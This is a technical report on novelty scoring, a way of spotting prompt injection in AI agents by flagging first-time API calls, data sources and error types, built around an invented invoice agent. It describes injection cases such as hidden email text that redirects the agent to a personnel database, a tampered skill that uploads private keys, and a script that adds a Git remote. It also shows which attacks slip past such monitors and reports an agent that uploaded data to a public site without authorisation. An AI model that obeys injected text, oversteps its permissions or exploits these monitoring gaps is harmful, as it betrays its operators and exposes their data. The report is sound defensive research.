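# Novelty scoring for AI agents: first-time API calls, data sources and error types as signs of prompt injection

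## What the method watches and the attack it is meant to catch

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling outside software in several steps. It might read an inbox, look something up in a database and then fill in a form, with each step depending on the result of the last. Novelty scoring is a way to detect prompt injection, which is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. The operator keeps a record of the agent's past events, called the history, and a monitoring program compares every new event with it. If the agent calls an operation, opens a data source or triggers a kind of error for the first time, the program scores how surprising that is, and a high score can raise an alert. Researchers applied the same idea to ordinary programs long before there were AI agents, and most of the evidence still comes from that work.

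### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, explains how that text leads to actions. The developer tells the model which tools exist and what arguments each one takes. The model's output can then include a structured request, called a tool call, with a tool name and arguments. Ordinary software runs the request, such as a database query or a file write, and adds the result, called the response, to the conversation. The model generates its next output from the longer text. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. A tool call to a service's programming interface, or API, is also an API call.

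OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs on the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the software appends each tool output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and a sentence from the second tool output is normally still in the prompt at the twentieth call, unless Codex has condensed the conversation because it got too long.

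In an invented example used throughout this report, a company has an invoice agent that processes supplier emails. The agent usually fetches an email, finds an order number in it, looks up the order, compares the amounts and drafts a payment. In three months it has made 20,000 calls, about 220 a day, but has used only 8 API operations and 400 data sources. Its 300 errors were of only 5 types.

Each of those steps passes through ordinary software outside the model, where the monitoring happens. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a detector that checks an agent's calls against its past runs, collects each tool's input, output and place in the sequence at a network gateway. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or internal reasoning, which the people who monitor an agent often can't access. However, a monitor of tool calls can't detect an injection that changes only what the agent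 tells its user, for instance by making it summarise an email falsely.

### How an injection enters through a response

The attack is indirect when the malicious text sits in content that the agent reads. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an external source that the agent consults. The problem arises when instructions from the external source influence the agent, although the source has no authority to direct it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer's system that asks a model to assess a job candidate's CV. The CV contains an instruction to ignore the model's existing instructions and call this candidate the best fit.

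With an agent the consequences go beyond a bad answer, because the text can change the next tool call. Liu and colleagues write the loop as a formula. At step $t$ the agent's action is

$$a_t = \pi(h_t, G, \mathcal{T}),$$

where $h_t$ is the run so far (all actions and responses, in order), $G$ is the task, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tools and $\pi$ is the agent's way of turning these into an action. An outsider who can email the company has no access to $G$, $\mathcal{T}$ or the model. But the outsider can determine the content of one response. If $o_t^*$ is the doctored response to action $a_t$, the next action is

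$$a_{t+1} = \pi(h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t^*), G, \mathcal{T}),$$

where $\oplus$ means "with this added at the end". The task and the tools are the same as before, and the action may be completely different.

Suppose a supplier's email to the invoice agent contains a hidden paragraph about staff bank details. The agent fetches the email, as it has done thousands of times, and the paragraph enters the prompt with the rest of the email. The agent would normally look up the order next, but it queries the personnel database instead, which appears nowhere in its 20,000 earlier calls. If the database denies the request, and none of the five known error types is a permission error, the denial is a second new event.

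Some responses are more dangerous than others. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026), a defence that learns an agent's normal limits from earlier runs, separates tools that retrieve data the operator controls, such as a contact list, from tools that retrieve what outsiders wrote, such as emails and attachments. By that division, the invoice agent's order lookups are fairly safe, and an attacker would get in through its inbox.

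*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) used attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on test applications to show that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called other APIs. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler has since found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and these tools can carry injected text too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security vendor Ox Security found prompt injection and tool poisoning (malicious instructions planted in a tool) in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. Because that figure covers only suspicious servers, it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent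 encounters an injection.

Developers try to block injected text with filters and special training, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that these measures impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none built in. The NCSC prefers to treat the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a privileged component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges for them. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes a fuller statement in which the agency warns that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated. If some injections will always get through, it makes sense to watch what the agent does afterwards.

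### The history as a stand-in for design intent

The operator wants to know whether an action falls within the agent's design intent, the range of tasks and actions for which the company deployed it. The *Agentic AI scoping matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires agents to act "within the limits of their intended design." But nobody has a full description of those limits. A developer gives the invoice agent some tools and a paragraph of instructions, and the model selects its actions at run time. Sequeira and Iqbal point out that even the operator does not know in advance everything such a system can do, or which sequence of calls it will use for a given request.

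Novelty scoring uses the agent's history in place of the missing description. The rationale is that an agent with a narrow job makes the same kinds of calls again and again, so after enough runs, most of what the job requires has occurred at least once. An event with no precedent is then either a rare part of the job or not part of it at all, and in the second case somebody may have redirected the agent. The personnel query fits the second case well.

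The first step is the weakest. Sequeira and Iqbal limit their claim to agents with a specific use, such as an email assistant, and exclude general-purpose assistants like Alexa. That seems right, because an assistant that people ask for anything will keep doing new things, so a first occurrence will mean little. Each agent also needs its own history. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* notes that an agent that answers questions from documents and an agent that writes code have very different normal patterns, so generic thresholds lead to false alarms or missed attacks. For example, a shell command is routine for a coding agent but would be very unusual for the invoice agent.

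Cloud providers already offer parts of this. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* says that GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, can detect "an agent suddenly calling services it has never accessed before", as well as calls at unusual times or from unexpected places. It gives no detection rates. The open-source detector documented in *Anomaly Detection* has separate alerts for an action or target that an agent has never used and for a sudden jump in activity. It raises no alerts until it has a profile of the agent. These product descriptions show that engineers find the idea sensible, but not that it catches injections.

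### New, abnormal and malicious

Behaviour can be new without being an attack, but it is easy to confuse the two without noticing. In *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces*, Fournier, Aloise and Costa (2023) make a similar distinction for ordinary software. They study a web server's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, and define a novelty as any deviation from previously observed behaviour. A new user or a rare query is therefore novel but perfectly normal. They argue that much of the research on anomaly detection really does novelty detection, because it learns what usually happens and labels everything else abnormal. Deciding whether the new behaviour is abnormal would take an additional mechanism.

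Fournier and colleagues trained models on a server's normal traffic and then disturbed the server in six ways. They overloaded the processor, switched off a cache, turned on excessive logging, cut the number of simultaneous connections, stopped the server from reusing connections and disabled encryption. All six made the traffic less predictable to the models. The researchers associate the disabled encryption and the overloaded processor (which could be secretly mining cryptocurrency) with an intruder. A developer could cause the other four by accident, so an operator can't tell from a high score alone whether the cause is an intruder or a mistake.

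First-time events are a narrower class than the novelties of that paper. A first-time event needs a category (an API operation, a data source or an error type) that is absent from the history. An anomaly is any departure from normal behaviour, including familiar events in odd amounts or a strange order. The two overlap, but neither contains the other. The invoice agent would be behaving abnormally if it looked up 900 orders in an hour, even though it had looked up orders before, while opening the file of a supplier who signed up yesterday would be new but normal. Liu and colleagues built their test data around a similar split between unseen, malicious traces and seen but abnormal ones. In one of their examples, a clinic agent goes through a familiar sequence of calls but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

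Malice is separate from familiarity and design intent because it depends on who caused an action and why. The log entry for the personnel query would look much the same if a curious clerk had asked for it. The three properties can therefore occur in any combination, as these cases from the invoice agent show.

| Event | Harmless case | Hostile case |
|---|---|---|
| New, inside design intent | The agent opens the file of a genuine new supplier for the first time. | A fraudster registers as a supplier, and hidden text in the first invoice makes the agent open the new file and draft a payment for goods nobody ordered. |
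| New, outside design intent | A clerk asks the agent for the office holiday calendar, which it has never opened. | The injected email makes the agent query the personnel database. |
| Familiar, inside design intent | The agent drafts a payment for an order that matches its invoice. | Hidden text makes the agent put the attacker's account number into a payment to a known supplier. |
| Familiar, outside design intent | The agent reopens a folder of sample recipes that a developer used to test it in the first week. | An injection makes the agent read the board minutes, as an earlier one did in the first month without anyone noticing. |

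First-time events occur only in the top two rows, and half of the cases there are harmless. The hostile cases in the bottom two rows produce no first-time event, and the changed account number may well be the most profitable attack of the four. Whether the method is worth running depends on how often each case occurs in practice.

Some products include the additional mechanism that Fournier and colleagues call for. The service described in Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* first uses lightweight statistical models to flag unusual sessions, then applies slower reasoning to those sessions to separate complicated but legitimate work from unauthorised action. Novelty scoring could help flag unusual sessions, but it is poorly suited to judging whether they are legitimate.

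### Three ways to count success

Three rates describe how well a detector like this performs. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that raise an alert. If testers send the invoice agent 50 emails whose injections succeed and 40 of them raise an alert, the rate is 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, so if an analyst opens 20 alerts and finds one attack, the precision for those alerts is 5%. Precision depends on how rare attacks are as well as on the detector.

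On two collections of simulated agent tasks, for example, Sequeira and Iqbal's *Agent-Sentry* blocked 94.3% of successful injections and let through about 95% of harmless runs. If a block counts as an alert, that is a true-positive rate of 94.3% and a false-positive rate of about 5%. These figures don't measure novelty alone, because the system also checks where each argument came from and passes doubtful cases to a second language model. The false-positive rate is also per run. When a run contains dozens of calls, an alert on 5% of calls would produce far more alerts than an alert on 5% of runs.

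Fournier and colleagues report an F-score, which combines precision with the true-positive rate, above 95% for most of their disturbances. But they count any detected novelty as a hit, whether or not anyone meant harm, and an operator looking for attacks would have to count most of those hits as false alarms. They also tuned the alert threshold separately for each disturbance, using samples of that disturbance, and nobody has such samples of an attack that has not happened yet.

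The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alert triggers. If it stops the agent, a supplier waits for a payment. If it only triggers a closer look, the harm is smaller. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes systems in which a fast first filter blocks nothing and each false alarm leads to one more check by a slower detector. That check takes on the order of a second when the slower detector is a language model.

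## What counts as a first-time API call, data source or error type

A program has to sort the names, addresses, numbers and messages in a log into categories before it can identify any of them as new. Every event would be new if the categories included exact time stamps, because no two calls share one, but with "used a tool" as the only category, nothing would be new after the first call. The operator has to choose categories between these extremes, separately for API calls, data sources and errors.

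When the invoice agent emails a supplier about a missing order number, a usable record of that call has the time, the agent's identity, an identifier for the run, the tool (mail), the operation (send), the arguments (recipient, subject, text and attachments) and the outcome, with any error code and message. The agent needs its own identity because, if it shares an account with the clerks, its events mix with theirs and anything a clerk has done counts as familiar. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026) describes how Microsoft gives agents their own identities so that a company can distinguish a person's actions from those an agent takes for that person.

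### API calls

The tool name is the easiest category to record, but it is coarse. The invoice agent lists, fetches and sends messages with the same mail tool, so if it had previously only read mail, the first message it sent would not count as new. A monitor that records the operation ("send mail") would detect the change. In many web APIs, the operation consists of a method, such as GET or DELETE, and an address that includes identifiers. The monitor has to replace the identifiers with a placeholder so that requests for orders 48213 and 48377 both count as "get order" rather than as two different operations.

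This doesn't work for tools with a single operation that can do almost anything. A coding agent usually has a tool that runs shell commands, and "run command" is no longer new after the first call. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a bibliography using a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts, that an attacker has altered. One script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then runs the normal check. The agent's log shows only one successful tool call. The AgentSpy monitor records the system calls of the agent and of every program it starts, so its log also includes the opening of the key file and the connection to the server. For an agent with a shell, the categories should be based on system calls. The invoice agent has only narrow tools, so its tool calls are probably informative enough.

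Even the operation can be too coarse a category for a narrow tool. Suppose 2,000 of the invoice agent's 20,000 calls were emails to suppliers, and an injected instruction now makes it send a list of unpaid invoices to a domain it has never written to. This is a first-time event if the category includes the recipient's domain, but not if it is only the operation of sending email.

| Category | Different values in 2,000 emails | The attacker's email | The next ordinary email |
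|---|---|---|---|
| Tool (mail) | 1 | Familiar | Familiar |
| Operation (send) | 1 | Familiar | Familiar |
| Operation and recipient's domain | 350 | New | Usually familiar |
| Operation and full address | 900 | New | New whenever a supplier has a new clerk |
| Operation and all arguments | 2,000 | New | New |

Recording the domain is probably the best choice for this agent, because it separates the attacker's address from most ordinary ones. This fails if the attacker uses a large free email provider that a supplier also uses, since the agent has written to that domain before. For those providers, the monitor could record the full address instead.

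Recording every argument is useless when one of them is free text, but recording a few selected arguments can help. The monitor could record which arguments the agent fills in, so the first use of the blind-copy field would count as new regardless of the address. It could also sort payments into bands, so that €4,210 and €4,350 fall in the same band and the first payment draft above €100,000 counts as new. None of these categories depends on who supplied the value; Agent-Sentry checks that separately.

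A new operation can mean that someone is exploiting a permission the agent has always had but never needed. If the mail tool can create forwarding rules, an attacker could have the agent forward all future invoices to an outside address, even though the agent's job requires no such rule. But a new operation can also come from the first year-end report, a newly installed tool, or a new version of the language model that solves the same task differently. A software release can also make an old operation look new by renaming "send email" to "send message". The developer can prevent this false alarm by entering both names as one category.

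### Data sources

For a data source, the log must record the name of what the agent opened and the direction the data moved. The monitor shortens each name to a part that stays the same across similar requests. It can reduce a database query to the database and table, a file path to its folder, an email to its mailbox, and a web address to its domain.

How far to shorten is again a choice. Suppose 390 of the invoice agent's 400 data sources are supplier folders, and the other 10 are sources such as the accounts inbox and the order table. If the monitor merged all the supplier folders into one category, 11 sources would remain. The agent's first visit to a new supplier's folder would then no longer count as a first-time event, whether the supplier was genuine or a fraudster who had registered as one. A first visit to the personnel database would still count, with or without the merging.

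The same source can also appear under several names. Cloud services often change their IP addresses, and a monitor that recorded those would treat a familiar service as new after each change. Bühler and colleagues use a separate record of network traffic to translate the IP addresses in their system log into host names. Similarly, if a company moves its order table to another database, somebody has to configure the monitor to treat the old and new tables as the same source.

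A new read may mean that the agent is collecting information its task doesn't require, while a new write may mean that data is leaving the company or that the agent is altering records. The monitor should store whether the agent read or wrote, along with the name of the source or destination. If the invoice agent reads price lists from a shared folder every day and then writes a file there for the first time, the write is new even though the folder is familiar. AgentSpy makes this distinction. Its developers point out that some other methods ignore reads because they don't change the system, although reading a folder of private keys can still break a rule.

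The direction in the log can be misleading, however. A request to fetch a web page also sends the page's address, and an injected instruction can make the agent put stolen data into that address. The log then shows a read even though the request sent data out. It is safer to treat the first contact of any kind with an outside domain as a possible write.

An agent may also write to a new destination when no attacker is involved. Bühler and colleagues describe a case from a series of disclosures that OpenAI began in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but uploaded it without authorisation to a public text-sharing website to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. An alert on the new destination would have been useful, even though the cause appears to have been the agent's own workaround. In other cases the new destination is legitimate, for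 example when a supplier asks for its confirmations through a new web portal.

A destination can be dangerous before an agent sends any data there. Bühler and colleagues tested a coding agent with five kinds of attack, each using instructions hidden in a skill that told the agent to run a malicious script. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those. Its alerts are based on fixed prohibitions, such as contacting a server that isn't on an allowlist, rather than on novelty. All four misses involved the same attack, in which the script added the attacker's server to the settings of the version-control program Git as a "remote", a place where the agent could later send code. The agent never sent any, so it broke no rule. The researchers suggest a custom rule that flags any new remote in tasks that have no reason to add one. Novelty scoring could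 also flag the new remote as a first-time event if it kept a history of configured destinations as well as contacted ones, but they did not test that.

### Error types

An error record should include the error code, the message, the operation that failed and its target. Codes are easy to compare, but messages usually contain details that differ every time. The monitor therefore turns messages into templates by replacing numbers, dates and identifiers with placeholders, then groups messages with the same template. "Order 48213 not found for supplier 88" and "Order 50107 not found for supplier 12" both become "Order [number] not found for supplier [number]". Grouping messages this way could reduce the invoice agent's 300 errors to 5 types. Bühler and colleagues mention template extraction as one way log researchers make low-level records comparable.

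The monitor can strip too little or too much from error messages. If it leaves order numbers in, every missing order produces a new error type. If it also removes table names, "Access to table personnel denied" has the same template as a refusal for the order table. The monitor can avoid the second mistake by storing the target in a separate field and checking whether the template or the target is new. Some tools also return errors as ordinary text in a response marked successful, and a monitor that checks only status codes would miss them.

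Four broad classes cover most of what an agent like this would encounter, and each can have a hostile or a harmless cause.

| Error class | How an injection could cause it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Refused permission | The agent queries the personnel database, to which it has no access. | An administrator withdraws a permission that the agent needs. |
| Missing object | The agent guesses the name of a table that doesn't exist. | A clerk has deleted an order. |
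| Malformed argument | The agent tries an unfamiliar operation and gets the format wrong. | A release makes the date format stricter. |
| Timeout | The agent requests every supplier record at once. | The network is slow. |

Refused permissions are probably the most informative for an agent with a narrow job. If the operator has granted exactly what the job requires, the agent rarely requests anything it isn't allowed to have, and its history may contain no refusals. The author of an injected email usually can't see those permissions and asks for whatever would be valuable. The redirected agent then requests something outside its permissions, and the access controls refuse the agent for the first time.

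New refusals can reveal an attack only if the agent's permissions are tight. If the invoice agent may read every database in the company, the personnel query succeeds and causes no error. New refusals are therefore signs of attacks that the access controls have already at least partly blocked. The alert is still useful because the injected text stays in the prompt and the agent may try something else next.

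Harmless exploration can also produce a new error. Bühler and colleagues had a coding agent do the bibliography task three times with an unaltered skill and no attacker. The agent tried a script for searching Google Scholar in only one run, and the script failed because a software component was missing. The agent still completed the task.

Software releases produce new errors too. A release may add a check that rejects requests the service used to accept, or change "Order not found" to "No such order", which gives an old error a new template. Such errors usually begin soon after the release and affect every agent that uses the service, while an injection is more likely to affect only the agent that read it. Comparing the first occurrence with the release calendar and the logs of other agents should explain many of these alerts, but it can't rule out an attack that begins on release day.

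Security teams already look for rare errors in cloud systems. *Rare AWS Error Code*, from the security software company Elastic, documents a detection rule for CloudTrail, the log of API calls in Amazon's cloud. The rule runs every 15 minutes, uses a machine-learning job to find unusual error codes in responses to API commands, and produces low-severity alerts. Elastic advises analysts to check the history of the error and the parameters of the request, and to ask whether the error came from failed attempts to list or open data or secrets. Elastic's list of harmless causes includes a service that is about to fail, bugs in automation scripts, changes to permissions, and troubleshooting by staff without sufficient rights. New services and new functions in existing scripts can also set off the rule.

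A rare code may have occurred before, so the rule covers more than first-time errors. Elastic has a separate rule for a sudden rise in one error, which may already be familiar. The distinction matters for agents because AWS recommends tracking their error rate. The most important error of the month could be a single refusal from the personnel database, which would hardly change that rate.

Elastic's rule applies to cloud logs in general, and its documentation gives no detection rate. Published tests of new error types on AI agents are hard to find. Bühler and colleagues compared agents' runs by commands, files and hosts, but not by errors. The argument about first refusals is plausible, but there is no measured detection rate to support it.

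### How fine the categories should be

Repeated runs of the same task show roughly how much harmless variation the categories must allow for. Bühler and colleagues ran the Codex agent with three language models on 77 tasks, three times each, and reduced every run to the commands it executed, the files it read or wrote and the hosts it contacted. They scored the similarity between runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for the same items in the same proportions. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60, against 0.30 for sets that included runs of a very different task. The categories therefore reflect what the agent is doing, but repeats of the same task overlap only partly. The score also falls when two runs use the same items in different proportions, so a similarity of 0.60 doesn't mean that 40% of the events were new.

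The bibliography task gives a more direct count. The agent, running GLM-5.3-Flash, passed all nine tests in each of the three runs. If the first two runs were the history, the third would contain at least seven first-time events, namely three commands, the reading of one script and contact with three websites. Two runs are a very short history, and a longer one would presumably already include some of the seven. A coarser category would also lower the count. If the monitor recorded only "contacts a website", none of the three sites would be new, but neither would an upload to an attacker's server. The researchers classed the agent's search on DuckDuckGo, one of the three sites, as network access that the task hadn't called for, although no attacker was involved.

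An operator can check for novelty at several levels of detail at once. For each email, the monitor could store the operation alone, the operation with the recipient's domain, and the operation with the full address. An email to a new clerk at a known supplier would be new only at the finest level, while an email to an unknown domain would be new at two levels. First-time calls at the coarser levels should be rarer in normal work and deserve more attention.

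This requires the log to contain detailed values. The monitor can shorten an address to its domain later, but it can't recover the address from the domain. Privacy rules may restrict what the log can store, because the arguments include personal data. A company could scramble each address the same way every time and store the result, which would let the monitor recognise repeats. The monitor could then group addresses by domain only if the company stored the domain separately.

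The best level also depends on the agent's job. A customer-support agent writes to members of the public all day, so a new recipient is almost no evidence of injection. For such an agent, AWS suggests tracking how much email it sends and whether it retrieves records across customers. The monitor could also score the second for novelty by recording only whether each file the agent opens belongs to the customer who wrote to it or to someone else. Ordinary new customers would then never cause a first-time event, but an injection that made the agent open another customer's file could, unless the agent had already done so for a legitimate reason.

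### What Microsoft Entra and MCPShield watch

Microsoft Entra, which companies use to manage identities and sign-ins, can detect something close to first-time use of a data source. Its ID Protection component builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity. Microsoft's May 2026 documentation lists a detection called "unfamiliar resource access" for agents that target resources they don't usually access. Such access may mean that an attacker is trying to reach sensitive resources beyond the agent's intended purpose. "Don't usually access" is looser than "have never accessed", and the documentation gives neither an exact threshold nor a detection rate.

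Another Entra detection, "failed access attempt", covers agents that tried and failed to reach resources they aren't authorised to use. Microsoft treats these failures as a possible sign that an attacker is testing an agent's token, the digital credential it signs in with. An injected agent that requested the personnel database could presumably leave a similar trace. The definition doesn't require the failure to be the agent's first. A further detection, "sign-in spike", is based on the number of sign-ins.

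All of these detections run offline, so Entra calculates them after the sign-in. Microsoft says the results can take up to 48 hours to appear in its reports. At 220 calls a day, the invoice agent could make about 440 more calls before an analyst saw the alert. The detections may still limit a longer attack, because a company can set a policy that blocks agents once Entra rates them as risky. Microsoft still labelled the agent detections a preview in June 2026, and *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (Microsoft, 2026) that month scheduled general availability for early July to early August.

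Microsoft has since announced Dynamic Agent Risk, a system meant to react while the agent is working, according to an October 2026 article in Help Net Security. It combines signals from identity, data, networks and the agent's own activity, including signs that the agent's actions are drifting from what the user or company intended. In the article's example, an expense-processing agent encounters suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action. The system can then remove the agent's permission to approve expenses but let it keep reviewing them. The article includes no test results.

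*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also monitors changes, but in the tools. It is designed to protect agents from untrusted MCP servers, the programs that provide their tools. A malicious server may behave well until the agent's owner trusts it, then change its behaviour. By default, MCPShield treats the first five calls to a server as the baseline. After every three further calls, a language model compares the server's recent behaviour with that baseline and scores the drift from 1 to 5.

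The model must choose its evidence from a fixed list of 11 signals, including new domains, new network connections, changes to the server's description of itself, reads of sensitive files, requests for API keys and a spike in errors. New domains and connections resemble first-time data sources. The error signal depends on how many errors occur, so a single error of a new type might not qualify.

MCPShield's instructions to the model state that changes alone are not malicious and that new domains can be harmless. A high score requires behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. For example, an invoice tool that contacted a second currency-rate service would be doing something new but consistent with its description, whereas starting to read private keys would conflict with it.

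Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield with 76 malicious servers and six language models. Before the drift check, MCPShield makes trial calls with invented data and runs the tool in a restricted environment. Against servers that turned malicious after gaining trust, the drift check caught 1% to 27% of the attacks, depending on the model, and the two earlier checks caught most of the rest. In the other five sets of attacks, the drift check caught nothing that the earlier checks had missed. The complete system also wrongly flagged an average of 2% to 29% of harmless servers, depending on the model. The researchers give no separate results for individual signals, so we can't tell how much the new domains contributed.

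## Building the history an event is compared with

Whether the invoice agent's query to the personnel database counts as a first-time event depends on which past events the monitor searches. If it searches the events of every agent in the finance department, and a payroll agent opens that database each month, the query isn't new. If it searches only the last 30 days, a report the agent last produced a year ago counts as new. The operator has to decide whose events go into the history, how long they stay there, and what to do with them when the agent changes or an attack gets into the history.

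### Whose events count

Suppose the company runs four copies of the invoice agent, one per office, serving 40 clerks in total. The finance department also has a payroll agent and an expenses agent. The monitor could compare an event with the history of one copy, of all four copies, or of all the finance agents, or with everything the agents have done for the same clerk. An event can be new in one of these histories and familiar in another.

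| Event | This copy | All four copies | Same clerk | All finance agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Lyon copy reads an exchange-rate table that the other three use daily. | New | Familiar | New | Familiar |
| An injected email makes the Lyon copy query the personnel database, which the payroll agent opens monthly. | New | New | New | Familiar |
| The Lyon copy opens a building contractor's folder for a clerk who has only ever handled office supplies. | Familiar | Familiar | New | Familiar |

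The exchange-rate table is a good reason to pool the histories of the copies. They have the same instructions and tools, so something that three of them do every day is hardly surprising from the fourth. Pooling agents with different jobs is riskier, because the payroll agent's routine work makes the personnel query look familiar. The contractor's folder looks new only when compared with the clerk's own history. She may be covering for a colleague, or an injection may have sent the agent there. But a separate history for each clerk would contain few calls. If the 40 clerks shared the 20,000 calls equally, each would have 500, and a lot of ordinary work would look new.

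Pooling can also hide repeats of an attack. If an attacker sends the same email to all four offices, the personnel query triggered by the first copy is new. If the monitor adds that query to the shared history at once, the other three copies raise no alert.

Some security products compare an event with several histories at once. Sentinel, Microsoft's service for analysing security logs, has separate flags for actions that are new for the user, new for the organisation, and uncommon among the user's peers. AWS says that GuardDuty's alerts show the expected behaviour of the user and of everyone else in the same account. Both products existed before most companies had agents, and neither description includes detection rates for prompt injections.

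Elastic's *New terms rules* documents a simple way to set the scope. A rule of this type raises an alert when a value, or a combination of up to three values, appears for the first time in a chosen period. A user and a computer that are each familiar can therefore still form a new pair. For the invoice agent, combining agent and data source would catch the personnel query even though the payroll agent already uses that source. Adding the clerk as a third value would also catch the contractor's folder, but it would raise many more harmless alerts.

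### The learning period

Every event is new while the history is empty, so the monitor has to collect events before it raises alerts. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends two to four weeks of collection for each agent. At 220 calls a day, the invoice agent would make about 3,100 to 6,200 calls in that time. The advice concerns measurements such as how often an agent selects each tool, and AWS gives no test of whether the period is long enough for first-time events. For AWS activity, Microsoft says Sentinel typically needs 7 to 14 days of steady data.

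The right time to start alerts depends on how much of its job the agent has done, which calendar time measures only crudely. The operator could instead count first-time events per day and start the alerts when the count levels off. The invoice agent's 8 operations would probably all occur within days, while new supplier folders would keep appearing for months, so alerts on new operations could start well before alerts on new data sources.

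Some agents run too briefly to complete a learning period. A company may start a coding agent for a single repair and delete it an hour later. MCPShield's five-call baseline would fit into that hour, but five calls show very little of a job. Attaching the history to the agent's configuration (its model version, instructions and tools) is more practical, because each new copy then starts with the events of earlier copies.

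The operator can also build the history before deployment. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes repeated test runs to establish how much an agent's behaviour normally varies in each class of scenario. A few runs won't be enough, because even the third run of the bibliography task that Bühler and colleagues repeated contained at least seven first-time events, and real work will include situations that no tester anticipated.

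Novelty scoring offers no protection during its learning period. Until that period ends, the company could restrict the agent to an allowlist or have a clerk approve each payment.

### How long events stay in the history

With a permanent history, each category is new only once. With a sliding window, the monitor compares an event only with those of, say, the last 90 days, so a category the agent hasn't used in that time counts as new again. Elastic's *New terms rules* recommends a window of 7 to 30 days for general use and 30 to 90 days for finding truly rare first appearances. Shorter windows produce more false alarms from infrequent values, and longer ones slow the search. Sentinel uses 180 days for a user's first use of an action or resource, 90 days for a new country and 30 days for a new browser.

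None of these windows covers a year. The invoice agent might export a ledger for the auditors and read an archive of old orders at each year-end close, and even a 180-day window wouldn't include the previous year's events. A 30-day window can miss a month-end task, since 31 days separate 31 July from 31 August. Similarly, Amazon's monitoring service CloudWatch, which tracks measurements such as call rates, trains on up to two weeks of data and, according to AWS, can't model one-time events like Black Friday. A 13-month window would cover the invoice agent's annual tasks, even if the close ran a little late.

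A permanent history solves the seasonal problem but keeps entries that no longer reflect the agent's job. If the company stops using a supplier archive in March and an injection makes the agent open it in November, the access won't count as a first-time event.

The history takes little storage if the monitor keeps one line per category with the date of its last use. For the invoice agent that means 413 lines per scope (8 operations, 400 data sources and 5 error types), however many calls it makes. Elastic advises against a fixed start date because the range to search keeps growing, but that applies to rules that search the raw logs. As a compromise, the monitor can also keep old entries and use their dates to report, for example, that the agent last exported the ledger 365 days ago, which is much more informative to an analyst than "new" or "familiar".

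### Resets and planned changes

The history becomes a worse guide when the agent changes. The agent may get new tools or a new model version. A new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may give it a different job, and new permissions let it read data it could not read before. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an executive of the security vendor Exabeam points out that an agent built to retrieve information may later gain the authority to trigger far more consequential processes.

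After a change, it makes more sense to reset only the affected part of the history than to erase all of it, because each full reset would require another learning period. With four weeks of learning and a new model version every month, the monitor would hardly ever raise an alert. When the operator installs a tool, the history needs new entries only for that tool's operations. When the operator withdraws a permission, they can delete the entries for the data it covered, so that any later access counts as new. A model update is harder to handle because it can affect every step. Running the new version on old tasks before its release would reveal some of the new events, and storing the model version with each entry would help analysts recognise the rest.

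A tool can also change without the operator's involvement, because an outside provider may run its MCP server. Zhou and colleagues include a change in the number of tools among MCPShield's signals. A novelty monitor could store a copy of every tool description and treat any unannounced change as a separate event.

The operator can register planned changes in advance. Suppose the invoice agent gets a tool for currency rates on 1 March. The register entry would name the agent, the operation "get rate", the rate service's domain, a start and end date, and the person responsible. Between those dates, the monitor marks matching events as expected in its log and sends no alert. A call to a second new domain would still be a first-time event. Microsoft similarly recommends that Sentinel users handle migrations and maintenance with time-limited filters rather than permanent suppression. It also advises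 analysts to check for recent role changes before they suppress an administrator's first-time actions.

The register should also record whether the effects will last. The rate lookups will continue, so they belong in the history. A one-day migration that makes the agent read every old order should be left out, because it would make the whole archive familiar. CloudWatch has an option to exclude such events from training, and AWS suggests using it for deployments and other unusual events. Each entry has to be narrow, since one that covered everything the agent did in a week would also cover an injection. The agent must not have permission to edit the register.

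### Contaminated histories

An injection that nobody notices during the learning period becomes part of the history, like the first reading of the board minutes in the earlier example. An attack can also enter the history gradually. Injected emails might lead the agent first to a shared finance folder, two weeks later to staff expense claims, and then to salary records. An analyst who compares each step only with the previous one may accept all three, although salary records are outside the job the agent did in its first month.

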